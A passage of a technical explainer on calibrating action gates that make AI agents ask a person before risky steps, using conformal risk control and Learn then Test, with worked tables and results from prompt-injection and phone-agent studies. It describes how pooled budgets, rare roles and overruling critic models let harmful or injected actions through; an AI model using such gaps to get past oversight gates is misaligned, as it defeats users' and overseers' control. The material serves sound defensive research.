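Weighting target violations more heavily did not protect targets in the comparison described earlier. With the risk-weighted loss, the rate of target violations was at least three times the permitted 1% on at least one model. The same was true of the other three pooled losses: the mean over arguments, a loss that weighted each argument by the inverse of how common its role was, and one based on the maximum risk. Only separate thresholds for each role kept to the limit on all six models.

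Rahman and colleagues use two imagined settings to explain why the plain average fails. In one, attackers change only email bodies, and in the other they change only payment accounts. The risk scores and pooled losses are identical, so calibration gives the same threshold in both. Protecting the accounts in the second setting requires shrinking the pooled budget from α to αp, here from 1% to 0.12%. The agent then does less useful work in the first setting too, where no account is at risk.

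Severity weights would distinguish the two settings, but they don't remove the factor of 1/p. The largest weight is 1, so violated targets still add at most pV to the pooled loss, and the bound remains α/p. Weighting targets by 1/p would cancel the factor, but conformal risk control needs a loss between 0 and 1. Scaling the weights down to fit that range also scales down the budget, so it becomes αp again.

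A single threshold also has to suit every kind of argument. The risk score measures how much closer an argument is to untrusted text than to the user's instructions. An email body that summarises a webpage will score high even when it is legitimate. A threshold strict enough for payment accounts is therefore likely to block many harmless emails, whatever the weights.

With separate thresholds, each role has its own budget and calibration cases. If an argument scores too high, the system can restore a trusted value for that argument alone, refuse the call, or ask a person. A weaker risk score hardly affected safety. At a 2% budget, the highest target violation rate on any model was 0.2% with a score that a deployed system could compute, and 0.3% with one that used the attacker's text.

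The protection greatly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Using the deployable score, agents with no defence completed 35.1% of tasks. With thresholds for each role, this fell to 9.9% if the system refused flagged calls and 25.2% if it restored trusted values. With the pooled gate, the rates were 27.4% and 35.0% respectively, partly because its budget was a much looser 10%. A simpler rule with a fixed threshold and no calibration gave rates of 27.2% and 32.3%, with similar target safety on data like that used to set it up. These figures are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agent could not try another route after a block.

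### When a role is too rare to calibrate

Setting a separate threshold for each role requires enough examples of that role. Each model had between 145 and 531 targets for calibration, enough for a 1% budget, but only between 0 and 22 credentials per split. The strictest budget the credentials could support averaged 6.7% on the model with the most credentials and 63.6% on the model with the fewest.

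Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, the other two high-risk roles. The pool was large enough to certify a 1% limit for every model, and they observed no credential violations. But the certificate covers only the average over the pool, so the α/p bound applies again. For GPT-4o, the pool held about 500 arguments, of which between 8 and 22 were credentials, depending on the split. A 1% limit on the pool could therefore allow a credential violation rate as high as 23% with 22 credentials, or 62% with 8. The absence of observed violations is encouraging, but there were only about 91 credentials across all six models. Certifying a 1% limit for credentials alone, with a failure probability of 5%, would take about 300.

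Even a certificate for a single role depends on how often attacks occur, because the average includes arguments nobody attacked. In these tests, attackers attacked 85% to 94% of targets. If they attacked only 1% in real use, a 1% budget would hold even if every attack succeeded. A developer who wants to limit the success rate of attacks has to calibrate only on attacked arguments.

### Matching the unit to the harm

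The unit of control should be large enough to include everything that makes an outcome harmful. A wrong account number is visible in a single argument, but a leak through a copied note is visible only in the whole episode. For an assistant that can do both kinds of harm, the episode is the safer default. Most users also want to know how often a task they hand over will end badly, which is a risk measured per episode.

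Rare arguments where mistakes do serious harm also need their own limit. Rahman and colleagues describe a separate loss for each role, in which an episode scores 1 if the gate lets through at least one violated argument of that role, and 0 otherwise. They recommend it when one episode has several arguments with the same role, since those arguments may be correlated and make the calibration set look larger than it is. A developer could replace the 1 with the largest severity weight among the violations, and the loss would still never fall as the threshold rises. The limits add up across roles, so three roles limited to 1% each allow a total expected loss of up to 3% per episode.

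For the office assistant, this would mean one limit for whole episodes and another for payment accounts, calibrated on episodes that include a payment. If one episode in ten includes a payment, a 1% limit on payments requires about 990 logged episodes. With 300 episodes, about 30 would include a payment, and the strictest possible limit would be 1/31, or about 3.2%. Until the log is longer, the developer could have the assistant ask before every payment, which requires no calibration.

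## Calibrating the threshold with conformal risk control

Once the developer has chosen a loss and a unit of control, the log gives the summed loss at any threshold. Conformal risk control uses those sums to pick one threshold for future cases. In the gate's notation, the rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced is to take the largest τ for which

(L₁(τ) + L₂(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

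Here Lᵢ(τ) is the loss in calibration case i, and B is the largest loss any case could have, including kinds of case that nobody has seen yet. If no threshold meets the condition, the gate has the agent ask for help in every case.

The office assistant's log has 999 proposals and its weights are at most 1, so the developer adds 1 to the summed loss and divides by 1,000. Suppose the budget is 0.005, equivalent to one lost payment per 200 proposals. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with every harm counted as 1.

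| Threshold τ | Help requests | Summed loss | (Summed loss + 1) / 1,000 | Number of harms | (Number of harms + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 450 | 0.14 | 0.00114 | 5 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 1.52 | 0.00252 | 17 | 0.018 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 3.05 | 0.00405 | 35 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 5.8 | 0.0068 | 58 | 0.059 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 8.6 | 0.0096 | 86 | 0.087 |

A threshold of 0.6 passes at 0.00405 and 0.8 fails at 0.0068, so the developer chooses 0.6. The assistant then sends 140 of the 999 proposals, or 14%, to a person.

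With an unweighted error budget of 6%, the developer would choose 0.8 instead, avoiding 80 help requests but doubling the severe harms from two to four. An unweighted budget of 5% would lead to 0.6, so on this log the developer could get the same gate without weights. The two rules can choose different thresholds when the mix of harms changes. If one of the 25 minor harms at τ = 0.6 had been a lost payment, the number of harms would still be 35, and the unweighted rule would choose the same threshold. But the summed loss would rise to 4.04 and the result to 0.00504, just over the weighted budget, so the weighted rule would reject 0.6.

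The developer can test more than five candidates. The summed loss is only 3.05 at τ = 0.6 and may go up to 4, so a finer search would probably find a slightly higher threshold that passes. Because the loss never falls as τ rises, the developer can scan upwards until a threshold fails. However, the gate acts when a score equals the threshold, so the summed loss jumps at the exact score of each harmful case. If the jump at 0.71 makes the loss exceed the limit, every value below 0.71 passes but 0.71 fails, so there is no largest passing value. Feng and colleagues avoid this by trying only the scores that appear in the calibration set.

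### Why the rule works

The average calibration loss fluctuates by chance, so choosing the largest threshold that keeps it within the budget is not enough, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose the log has only ten proposals, all harmless. The average loss is then zero at every threshold, so even a dangerous assistant would never ask. With B included, the result is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is over the budget, so the assistant keeps asking until the log is longer.

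The proof compares the developer's threshold with one that nobody can compute in practice.

1. Imagine that the developer already knows what the next proposal would lead to, and adds it to the log to make 1,000 cases. Call τ* the largest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 is at most α.
2. Shuffling the cases does not change τ*. Because the cases are exchangeable, the next proposal is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Its expected loss at τ* is therefore the average over all of them, which is at most α.
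3. In reality the developer doesn't know the next loss, only that it is at most B. Any threshold that passes with B in its place would also pass with the true loss, so the developer's threshold is never higher than τ*.
4. Lowering a threshold never raises the loss. The expected loss at the developer's threshold is therefore no higher than at τ*, and so at most α.

Like KnowNo's coverage guarantee, this limit holds even if the risk score is poor. It also applies to the average risk over possible logs, so the true risk with one particular log can be above 0.005.

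The last step fails if the loss can decrease as τ increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct such a loss for which the same rule gives an expected loss as close to B as they like. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds such losses in terms of how much the risk changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set.

### How much of the budget the rule leaves unused

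Adding B makes the rule cautious, but only slightly if the log is long. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least

α − 2B/(n + 1)

For the office assistant, the lower bound is 0.005 − 0.002 = 0.003, so the expected loss would lie between 0.003 and 0.005. With 9,999 cases instead of 999, the lower bound would rise to 0.0048. No smaller gap between the bounds holds for every loss that meets the required conditions.

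The lower bound needs more assumptions than the upper one. The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, losses can't be negative, and any threshold fixed in advance must have zero probability of falling on a jump in the loss. A gate satisfies the last condition if its scores vary continuously and the developer searches all thresholds. More of the budget can go unused if the developer searches only a short list of thresholds, like the five in the table, or sets the budget above the harm caused by an assistant that never asks.

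In experiments with graded losses, the average loss came close to its target. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of 10% for the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the share averaged 9.87%. In another test, the loss was the distance between the predicted and true classes in a tree of image categories, much like the drug distances in the medication study. With 30,000 calibration images and a target of 0.05, the loss averaged 0.0499. Like a harm loss, these losses are graded, but they measure a model's errors on images rather than the consequences of an agent's actions.

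The polyp results also varied between splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. Part of that variation comes from the limited number of test images.

A newer method, from Bai and Ramdas's *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), uses some of the remaining budget. The standard rule adds the same B at every setting, even where the worst possible loss is much smaller. The new method starts from a variant that lets the bound depend on the setting. A step called recertification then computes how much budget is left over for each possible next case and relaxes the setting accordingly. The result is never more cautious than the standard rule. In a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, the average loss was 14.21%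 under the standard rule and 14.95% under repeated recertification. This cut the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

However, the simplest form of recertification doesn't help a gate. It requires that the loss in any possible case rise by at most α, but a bad payment that the gate newly lets through raises the loss from 0 to 1. The variable bound is more promising. Suppose a fixed rule gives every action capable of severe harm a risk score of at least 0.7. At any threshold below 0.7, the assistant can do at most moderate harm without asking, so the developer can add 0.1 at those thresholds instead of 1. Nobody appears to have tested this on an agent, but it follows directly from the theorem.

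### The smallest and largest useful budgets

Even if the log contained no harm, the result for the office assistant would be (0 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.001. No threshold can pass if the budget is below B/(n + 1), which is why Rahman and colleagues could not certify credentials separately.

At the other end, the result for an assistant that never asks is 0.0096, so with any budget of 0.0096 or more, the rule selects τ = 1.0 and the gate has no effect. The useful budgets lie between 0.001 and 0.0096, a narrow range that someone used to error rates of 5% or 10% could easily miss.

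Small changes within that range can matter. With a budget of 0.004, the developer would have to choose τ = 0.4, but with 0.0041 they could choose 0.6, which avoids 110 help requests. The proof assumes that the budget α is fixed before the developer sees the calibration cases, so it does not cover a budget picked from the table because it gives a convenient number of requests. A developer who wants to explore budgets should do so on an older log and keep the calibration set for the final choice.

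### When something worse could happen

B depends on the worst harm the assistant could do, even if it has never done it. Suppose the assistant could also wipe the company's backups, which the developer considers ten times as bad as a lost payment and so gives a weight of 10. This has never happened in the log, so the summed losses stay the same, but B rises from 1 to 10.

No threshold in the table now passes. At τ = 0.2 the result is (0.14 + 10) / 1,000 = 0.01014, about twice the budget, and even a log with no harm would give 0.01. For 10/(n + 1) to be within the budget of 0.005, the developer needs at least 1,999 cases, and that is enough only if the summed loss at the chosen threshold is zero. If harm continued at the same rate as in this log, the developer would need about 2,060 cases to justify τ = 0.2 and about 5,130 to return to τ = 0.6.

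Dividing all the weights by 10 so that their maximum is 1 again doesn't avoid the problem, because the developer must also divide the budget by 10. A lost payment would then have a weight of 0.1, and the result for an assistant that never asks would fall to (0.86 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.00186. If the developer left the budget at 0.005, that result would be within it, and the gate would let everything through.

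Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest mapping an unbounded loss to a bounded range with a function such as the inverse tangent. The theorem then applies, but it limits the expected transformed loss instead of the expected original loss. The inverse tangent of 10 is less than twice that of 1, so wiping the backups would count as less than two lost payments.

Another shortcut is to set B from the data. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026), a study of models that predict energies and forces between atoms, sets B to 0.95 times the largest loss in the calibration set. The average loss still followed the target closely, and lowering the factor to 0.8 made little difference. But the theorem requires a B that no loss can exceed, and this B is smaller than the largest calibration loss.

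Setting B to the largest loss in the log is much riskier when disasters are rare. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would wipe the backups and the gate lets it through. This adds 0.01 to the expected loss, twice the whole budget. But a log of 999 independent proposals has a 37% chance of containing no such case. A developer using that log would set B to 1 and choose τ = 0.6 without seeing any sign of the problem.

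Changing what the assistant can do is usually easier than collecting thousands more cases. If the developer removes the assistant's permission to delete backups, or makes it ask before every such deletion regardless of the risk score, the worst remaining outcome is a lost payment and B returns to 1. The log then supports the original threshold again.

### CORA, a calibrated gate for phone agents

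CORA, which Feng and colleagues published in April 2026, applies the rule to a phone agent. Its harm label is yes or no, so B is 1.

To produce the risk score, Feng and colleagues added a small scoring layer to AutoGLM-Phone-9B, a model that reads screenshots, and trained it on 1,588 proposed steps, about half of them harmful. The scorer receives the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the exact step the agent proposes. Including the step lets the scorer distinguish a tap on "Cancel" from a tap on "Confirm Transfer" on the same screen. The goal stays fixed throughout the task, and the scorer treats text on the screen as evidence, not instructions, which is meant to protect against planted commands.

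Feng and colleagues kept the calibration data separate from the training data. In tests on a held-out pool of 1,075 steps with a budget of 5%, calibration gave a threshold of 0.952. The gate let through 89.95% of steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and carried out. The scorer was worse without the fixed goal, and a threshold of 0.7 then allowed harm in 5.58% of steps, up from 1.30%. Calibration adapted by lowering the threshold to 0.378, which kept harm at 4.19%.

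The gate used less than half of its 5% budget, which is more cautious than we would expect from the lower bound for a sample of this size. A cluster of harmful steps with nearly the same score just above 0.952 could explain this, but Feng and colleagues give no reason.

The limit covers only what the gate itself lets through. A separate test on 1,075 held-out steps included the second model, which reviews rejected steps. At the same threshold of 0.952, harm rose to 5.67%, over the budget, and the share of steps carried out rose to 93.30%. The second model probably released some steps that the gate had stopped. If both tests used the same steps, nearly all the steps it released were harmful. A developer who lets another model overrule the gate should therefore calibrate the whole system and count any harm that follows a rejection.

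Feng and colleagues also tested CORA on the harmful half of their Phone-Harm benchmark. The table shows the share of all steps that were harmful and carried out.

| System | Harmful steps carried out | Steps carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no gate | 0.40% | 37.50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no gate | 0.84% | 43.33% |
| AutoGLM, no gate | 3.58% | 44.44% |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% |
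| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, no gate | 5.73% | 54.55% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.47% |

CORA's harm rate was about eleven times that of GPT-5 mini and higher than that of AutoGLM without a gate. Its advantage is that it carried out far more steps, but that is not clearly a good thing on a set of harmful tasks. Feng and colleagues report the share of steps carried out as the "Goal Achievement Rate", although by their own definition it does not measure whether goals were reached.

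Small differences in these results deserve little weight because the published figures are not fully consistent. For GPT-5 mini, the reported harm is 0.34% among the steps carried out and 0.40% among all steps, but by definition the first figure can't be lower than the second.

The benefit is clearer on harmless tasks. In the harmless half of Phone-Harm, CORA called its second model in 0.42% of steps, compared with 19.23% in the harmful half. On 20 ordinary tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, AutoGLM completed eight with CORA and six in an earlier run without it. That difference is too small to show that the gate improves performance, but there is no sign that it makes performance much worse.

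None of the Phone-Harm figures tests the theorem directly, because the calibration and test steps are not exchangeable. Feng and colleagues used the benchmark only as an external test. People wrote its tasks independently of the calibration data, and the harmful half contains far more danger than ordinary phone use. The theorem therefore does not bound the harm rate on Phone-Harm, and a rate above or below 5% would not show whether the guarantee holds. A direct test would repeatedly split one pool of episodes into calibration and test sets, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did with their images, and compare the average harm with the budget.

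CORA's loss also ignores the severity of harm, although Phone-Harm divides its harmful tasks equally into medium, high and critical risk. To use these levels, developers would need to grade the calibration cases in the same way.

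## Calibrating with Learn then Test

Conformal risk control limits the average risk over possible logs, but the developer has only one log. If a hundred developers each calibrated the same assistant on their own log, the average of their true risks would be at most 0.005, but thirty or forty of those risks could still be higher.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method that limits how many would be over. The user chooses a failure probability δ as well as a risk budget α, and the method guarantees that

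P(R(τ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ̂ is the threshold chosen from the log, and R(τ̂) is its true risk, meaning its expected loss on future cases. The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, R(τ̂) can exceed the limit only if the calibration set is bad, which happens with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.1, on average no more than ten of the hundred developers would choose a threshold whose true risk exceeds the limit.

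This guarantee is usually the stronger one, but it doesn't imply the other, because it doesn't limit how far over budget the unlucky ten can be. If they lost 1 in every case, the expected loss over all hundred could reach 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.10. A real gate would stay far below that, since the office assistant loses only about 0.0086 per proposal even when it never asks. A developer who wants both guarantees can run both methods and use the lower threshold.

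### Testing a single threshold

Learn then Test starts from the null hypothesis that a threshold is unsafe, meaning that its true risk is above the budget. The developer then computes a p-value from the log. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is δ or less is at most δ (for example, it has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less). A p-value of δ or less is therefore enough evidence to certify the threshold.

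For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value:

p = min( exp(−n · h(min(R̂, α), α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) )

h(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

R̂ is the average loss in the log and n is the number of cases. The first term depends on how far R̂ is below the budget α, and equals 1 if R̂ is at or above it. The second term treats the summed loss, rounded up, as a count of worst-case harms. It equals e (about 2.718) times the probability of seeing that many or fewer if they happened at a rate of α. Both terms bound the same probability, so the developer can use the smaller one.

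At τ = 0.2, the office assistant's summed loss of 0.14 gives an average of 0.00014, and h is 0.00437. The first term is exp(−999 × 0.00437), or about 0.013. The second term is e times the chance of at most one worst-case harm in 999 cases at a rate of 0.5%. That chance is 0.040, so the term is 0.109. The p-value is the smaller of the two terms, 0.013.

| Threshold τ | Help requests | Average loss | p-value | Result at δ = 0.1 |
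|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 450 | 0.00014 | 0.013 | Certified |
| 0.4 | 250 | 0.00152 | 0.19 | Testing stops |
| 0.6 | 140 | 0.00305 | 0.64 | Not tested |
| 0.8 | 60 | 0.00581 | 1 | Not tested |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.00861 | 1 | Not tested |

### Testing thresholds in order

Each extra test adds another chance of certifying a bad threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With five thresholds, each would need a p-value of 0.02 or less, and τ = 0.2 would still pass. With 1,000 thresholds, each would need 0.0001 or less. No threshold could pass on this log, because even 999 harmless cases give a p-value of 0.0067.

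Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need a correction for testing several thresholds. Before looking at the log, the developer orders the thresholds from most cautious to most permissive. They then test each one at the full δ and stop at the first failure. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) proves that the chance of certifying any threshold whose true risk is over the budget is at most δ. If any thresholds are over the budget, the procedure must certify the first of them in the order before it can certify the others, and the chance of that is at most δ.

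For the office assistant, τ = 0.2 passes and τ = 0.4 fails, so the developer uses 0.2. The assistant then makes 450 help requests on the log, compared with 140 under conformal risk control. The stronger guarantee therefore requires 310 more requests. Conformal risk control allows a summed loss of up to 4 on this log, while Learn then Test allows only about 1.05, which is one lost payment and very little else.

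The caution is needed because the log may understate how often payments are lost. It contains two lost payments at τ = 0.6. If lost payments occurred in 0.5% of proposals, enough to use up the whole budget on their own, about 12% of logs this long would still contain two or fewer. That is more than the 10% chance of failure the developer accepts, so the developer can't rule out a 0.5% rate.

The developer can avoid some of the extra requests by testing a finer list of thresholds, because fixed-sequence testing doesn't require a stricter test at each threshold when the list is longer. At a threshold just below the score of the one bad payment that τ = 0.4 lets through, the summed loss is at most 0.52 and the p-value is at most 0.037. With a fine list, the developer could therefore raise the threshold at least that far. If that payment scored 0.38, the assistant would make far fewer than 450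 requests.

### Better bounds and longer logs

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier method that gives the same kind of guarantee when the loss never falls as the agent gets more autonomy. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting. It then chooses the most permissive setting where that bound, and the bound at every more cautious setting, is below the budget. With the same inequality, this amounts to fixed-sequence testing that starts from the most cautious setting.

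Their method already allowed for unequal harm. In their opening example, a model returns a set of possible diagnoses for a brain scan, and the loss is 100 for leaving out a stroke but 0.1 for leaving out "normal". They also assigned a random loss between 0 and 1 to leaving out each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 30,000 calibration images, the sets controlled the weighted risk at the intended level over 100 random splits. As in the medication study, these weights apply to omissions from a set, not to actions.

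Bates and colleagues warn that the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound can be very loose for graded losses because it ignores how much they vary. For such losses, they recommend the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, which works like a series of bets that the true risk is below the budget α. Each case with loss L multiplies the bettor's capital by 1 − ν(L − α), where the stake ν is between 0 and 1 and depends on the earlier cases. A threshold passes if the capital ever exceeds 1/δ, which is 10 here.

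This bound is of limited help with rare disasters. At full stake, a harmless case multiplies the capital by 1.005, while a lost payment multiplies it by 0.005. At τ = 0.4, the capital needs roughly 550 cases without a lost payment to reach 10. The threshold therefore passes if the only lost payment comes in the last third of the log, but fails if it is the 300th case. The developer must fix the order of the cases beforehand, so the result is partly luck. A harm loss with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 varies almost as much as a yes-or-no loss, because the severe cases account for nearly all the variance.

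A longer log is more reliable. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, give the minimum number of cases for a certificate when none of them is harmful:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For the office assistant, this minimum is 460 cases, compared with 199 for conformal risk control. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the minimum to 919. If harm continued at the rate in the log, the developer would need about 1,400 cases to certify τ = 0.4 and about 5,000 to certify τ = 0.6. Both estimates fit the rule of thumb from Bates and colleagues' simulations, which is a few thousand cases for a budget of 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

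### How often simpler rules go over budget

Messoudi and Mansar also measured the benefit of the extra caution. They studied programs that use a model's risk score to allow or block an input, or to discard or keep a document. They compared three ways of choosing the threshold across 47 pairs of models and datasets and six budgets from 5% to 50%, with δ = 0.1 for Learn then Test.

| Rule | Thresholds evaluated | Over budget on test data | Average excess |
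|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the score as a true probability | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Meet the budget on the calibration data | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

The second rule went over budget about half the time, as expected of a rule that leaves no margin for chance. The comparison did not include conformal risk control, but that method adds only one worst-case loss, so with a long log it probably behaves much like the second rule. The excesses were usually small, which matters to a user deciding how much to give up to avoid them.

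Learn then Test gave no certificate in 129 of the 282 settings, and at a budget of 5% it gave one in only 10 of 47. Each dataset had a single random split and a test set of at most 1,050 examples, so some of the apparent failures are probably due to noise.

Messoudi and Mansar used a yes-or-no loss in this study, but they averaged it over only the inputs that the program allowed or discarded. For an agent, the corresponding average is over the actions it carries out, which Learn then Test covers and conformal risk control does not. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that fixed-sequence testing is valid even if the risk rises and falls. But if the risk peaks above the budget and then drops, testing will usually stop at the peak and never reach the good thresholds beyond it. The same paper uses the name "CRC procedure" for a scan that takes a failure probability,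 δ, as an input, so checking the guarantee for δ is more reliable than going by a method's name.

### Limiting harm and help requests together

A user may want to limit help requests as well as harm. Learn then Test can do this by treating the help rate as a second risk, with a loss of 1 when the agent asks and 0 when it doesn't. For each threshold, the developer computes a p-value for each risk and keeps the larger one. A threshold is bad if at least one of its risks is over its limit. The p-value for that risk has at most a 10% chance of being 0.1 or less, and the larger of the two p-values is at least as high, so the developer doesn't need to split δ between the risks.

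Angelopoulos and colleagues tested Learn then Test on small photographs, using 8,000 for calibration. They limited two error rates together, at 5% and 1%. With δ = 0.1, one of their testing procedures broke the limits in 10% of 1,000 random splits, which is the full failure rate that δ allows.

The order of testing becomes harder to choose, because raising τ increases harm but reduces help requests. Suppose the office assistant may ask about at most 20% of proposals. At τ = 0.2 it asks about 45% of them, so the larger of the two p-values is 1 and testing from the cautious end stops immediately. The developer could start at several points and divide δ among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest about 20 starting points, but each would then need a p-value of at most 0.005. The lowest possible p-value on this log is 0.0067, so none could pass.

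*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses part of the calibration data to find a good order for testing the settings. It keeps only the settings that no other setting beats on every objective, ranks them by estimated p-value, and runs the fixed-sequence test on the rest of the data. This suits systems with several adjustable parameters, such as the language models it speeds up by skipping layers and dropping words. But if half of the office log were set aside to find the order, only about 500 cases would remain for testing, barely more than the minimum of 460.

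When the developer has only one threshold to set, it is simpler to limit only harm and then use the highest certified value. The guarantee covers every certified value at once, so the developer can choose among them by help rate, even when measuring that rate on the same log.

### An early robot application

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) applies Learn then Test to robots that have to guess what a person wants. Its method, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), predicts several possible intentions and works out the best action for each. If two intentions lead to the same action, RCIP adds their confidences. For example, a robot unsure whether a carrot belongs with "vegetables" or "produce" doesn't need to ask if both go in the same bin. Otherwise, the robot decides when to ask much as KnowNo does.

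RCIP needs Learn then Test because it searches over two settings, the cut-off and the temperature. The temperature controls how strongly the model's confidence concentrates on its top-ranked options. Lidard and colleagues tested 2,000 cut-offs and five temperatures with 400 calibration scenarios and a failure probability of 1%. An earlier preprint used 500 scenarios. The table compares RCIP with KnowNo, which adjusts only the cut-off.

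| Task | Successful plans, RCIP | Successful plans, KnowNo | Plans with help, RCIP | Plans with help, KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through narrow hallways (simulated) | 86% | 87% | 27% | 58% |
| Moving around a home with a person (simulated) | 86% | 88% | 0% | 58% |
| The same home task, preprint version | 86% | 86% | 34% | 48% |
| Sorting objects by category | 76% | 75% | 87% | 98% |
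| Sorting with two arms | 75% | 75% | 85% | 93% |

RCIP asked for less help in every task at nearly the same success rate. The 0% is hard to explain, because a planner that always took its most confident action without asking succeeded only 61% of the time in that task. The hallway result and the preprint's home result are probably better guides to the size of the gain. Anyone reusing the method should take the p-value formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues, because Lidard and colleagues' version has a maximum where the minimum of R̂ and α belongs. As printed, it would give low p-values to settings with very high losses.

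For tasks with many steps, RCIP scores a whole sequence by its least confident step, as KnowNo does. In the calibration sequences, the robot has done everything right so far. After a wrong action, it may face situations unlike any in the calibration set and may ask for help more often. Lidard and colleagues account for this by adding the miscoverage limit to the calibrated limit on the help rate. If miscoverage is at most 15% and the calibrated help rate is at most 20%, the true help rate is at most 35%. With the same miscoverage limit, a user who wants a help rate of at most 30% must calibrate for 15%, and a user who wants at most 10% can't get a certificate.

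RCIP used binary losses for whether the right action was missing and whether the robot asked for help. The single-step theorem would hold unchanged with severity weights. The sum of limits also works for a graded loss, since no loss exceeds 1, but it would be useless for rare harm because a harm budget of 0.5% with 15% miscoverage gives a bound of 15.5%. Calibrating on stopped prefixes, as Yu and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the gate hands over at its first rejection.

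Later work has kept the yes-or-no losses. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) uses conformal risk control on 100 robots to calibrate route choices for damaged robots. It counts a route as a failure if its chance of success is below 70%, so a route with a 69% chance counts the same as one with a 5% chance. No published robot or agent system appears to have used Learn then Test with a graded harm loss.

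### When no threshold meets both limits

Sometimes no setting passes the test. Lidard and colleagues varied both limits in the hallway task and found fewer valid settings as the limits became stricter, until there were none. A good setting may still exist when none passes, and the estimates at each threshold help to identify the problem.

With a help limit of 20%, no threshold in the office table passes both tests, although at τ = 0.6 the average loss of 0.31% and the help rate of 14% are within their limits. The help rate passes its test easily, but the harm test gives a p-value of 0.64. This is probably because there is too little data, and about 5,000 cases would probably settle it. With a help limit of 10%, only τ = 0.8 and τ = 1.0 keep the help rate low enough, and their average losses of 0.58% and 0.86% exceed the harm budget. More data would probably confirm that no threshold meets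 both limits, so the developer would need a better risk score, a safer assistant or a looser limit.

As with conformal risk control, loosening a limit after seeing the results breaks the guarantee. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) gives a method for choosing the limit after seeing the results, provided the losses move in one direction as the threshold increases. The method computes bounds that, with probability 1 − δ, hold at every threshold in a range simultaneously. The user can then look at the whole trade-off, pick a threshold and use the limit given by its bound. These bounds have to be wider than a bound for a single threshold, and the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues tried performed poorly in their experiments.

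Until the developer resolves the conflict, the assistant can stay within the harm budget by asking for help every time, but it can't also stay within the help limit.

### Choosing between the two methods

Conformal risk control suits a gate with one threshold, a loss that never falls as τ rises, and a short log. It also suits a company that calibrates a separate gate for each of several hundred customers, because the company's total harm depends on the average harm over many calibration sets, and the method limits that average.

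Learn then Test is the better choice when one calibration must last a long time, or when the harm from an unlucky log would fall on a single developer or customer. It is also safer for prediction sets whose loss rises and falls, for averages over only the actions carried out, and for systems with several settings or limits. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to set the single threshold for invented statements and Learn then Test to choose the two settings for omissions.

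Learn then Test also makes a slightly stronger assumption. Its p-values require independent draws from one distribution, while conformal risk control needs only exchangeable cases. This is another reason to calibrate on whole episodes, or to take only one action from each.

The office assistant will run for months on one log, so Learn then Test fits it better if its users can tolerate 450 requests for help per 999 proposals. The developer can start at τ = 0.2 and recalibrate when there are enough new cases to support a higher threshold. Each recalibration has its own 10% chance of failure, so waiting for several thousand cases is better than testing again every week.

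## What a limit on expected loss says about severe harm

With a budget of 0.005, the office assistant's expected harm loss is at most 0.005 per proposal. Its users will probably want to know how often it may lose a payment, and Markov's inequality gives an answer. Take any severity weight v. When the assistant does harm of weight v or more, the loss is at least v, and otherwise it is at least zero. The expected loss is therefore at least v times the probability of such harm. If the expected loss is at most α, it follows that

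P(L ≥ v) ≤ α/v

| Harm | Weight v | Highest rate the budget allows | Rate in the log at τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Moderate or worse | 0.1 | 5% | 1.0% |
| Any | 0.01 | 50% | 3.5% |

A budget that seems strict would thus allow the assistant to book a meeting at the wrong hour in half of its proposals. Conformal risk control limits these rates on average over possible logs and future proposals. Learn then Test limits the true rates at the chosen threshold for all but 10% of possible logs.

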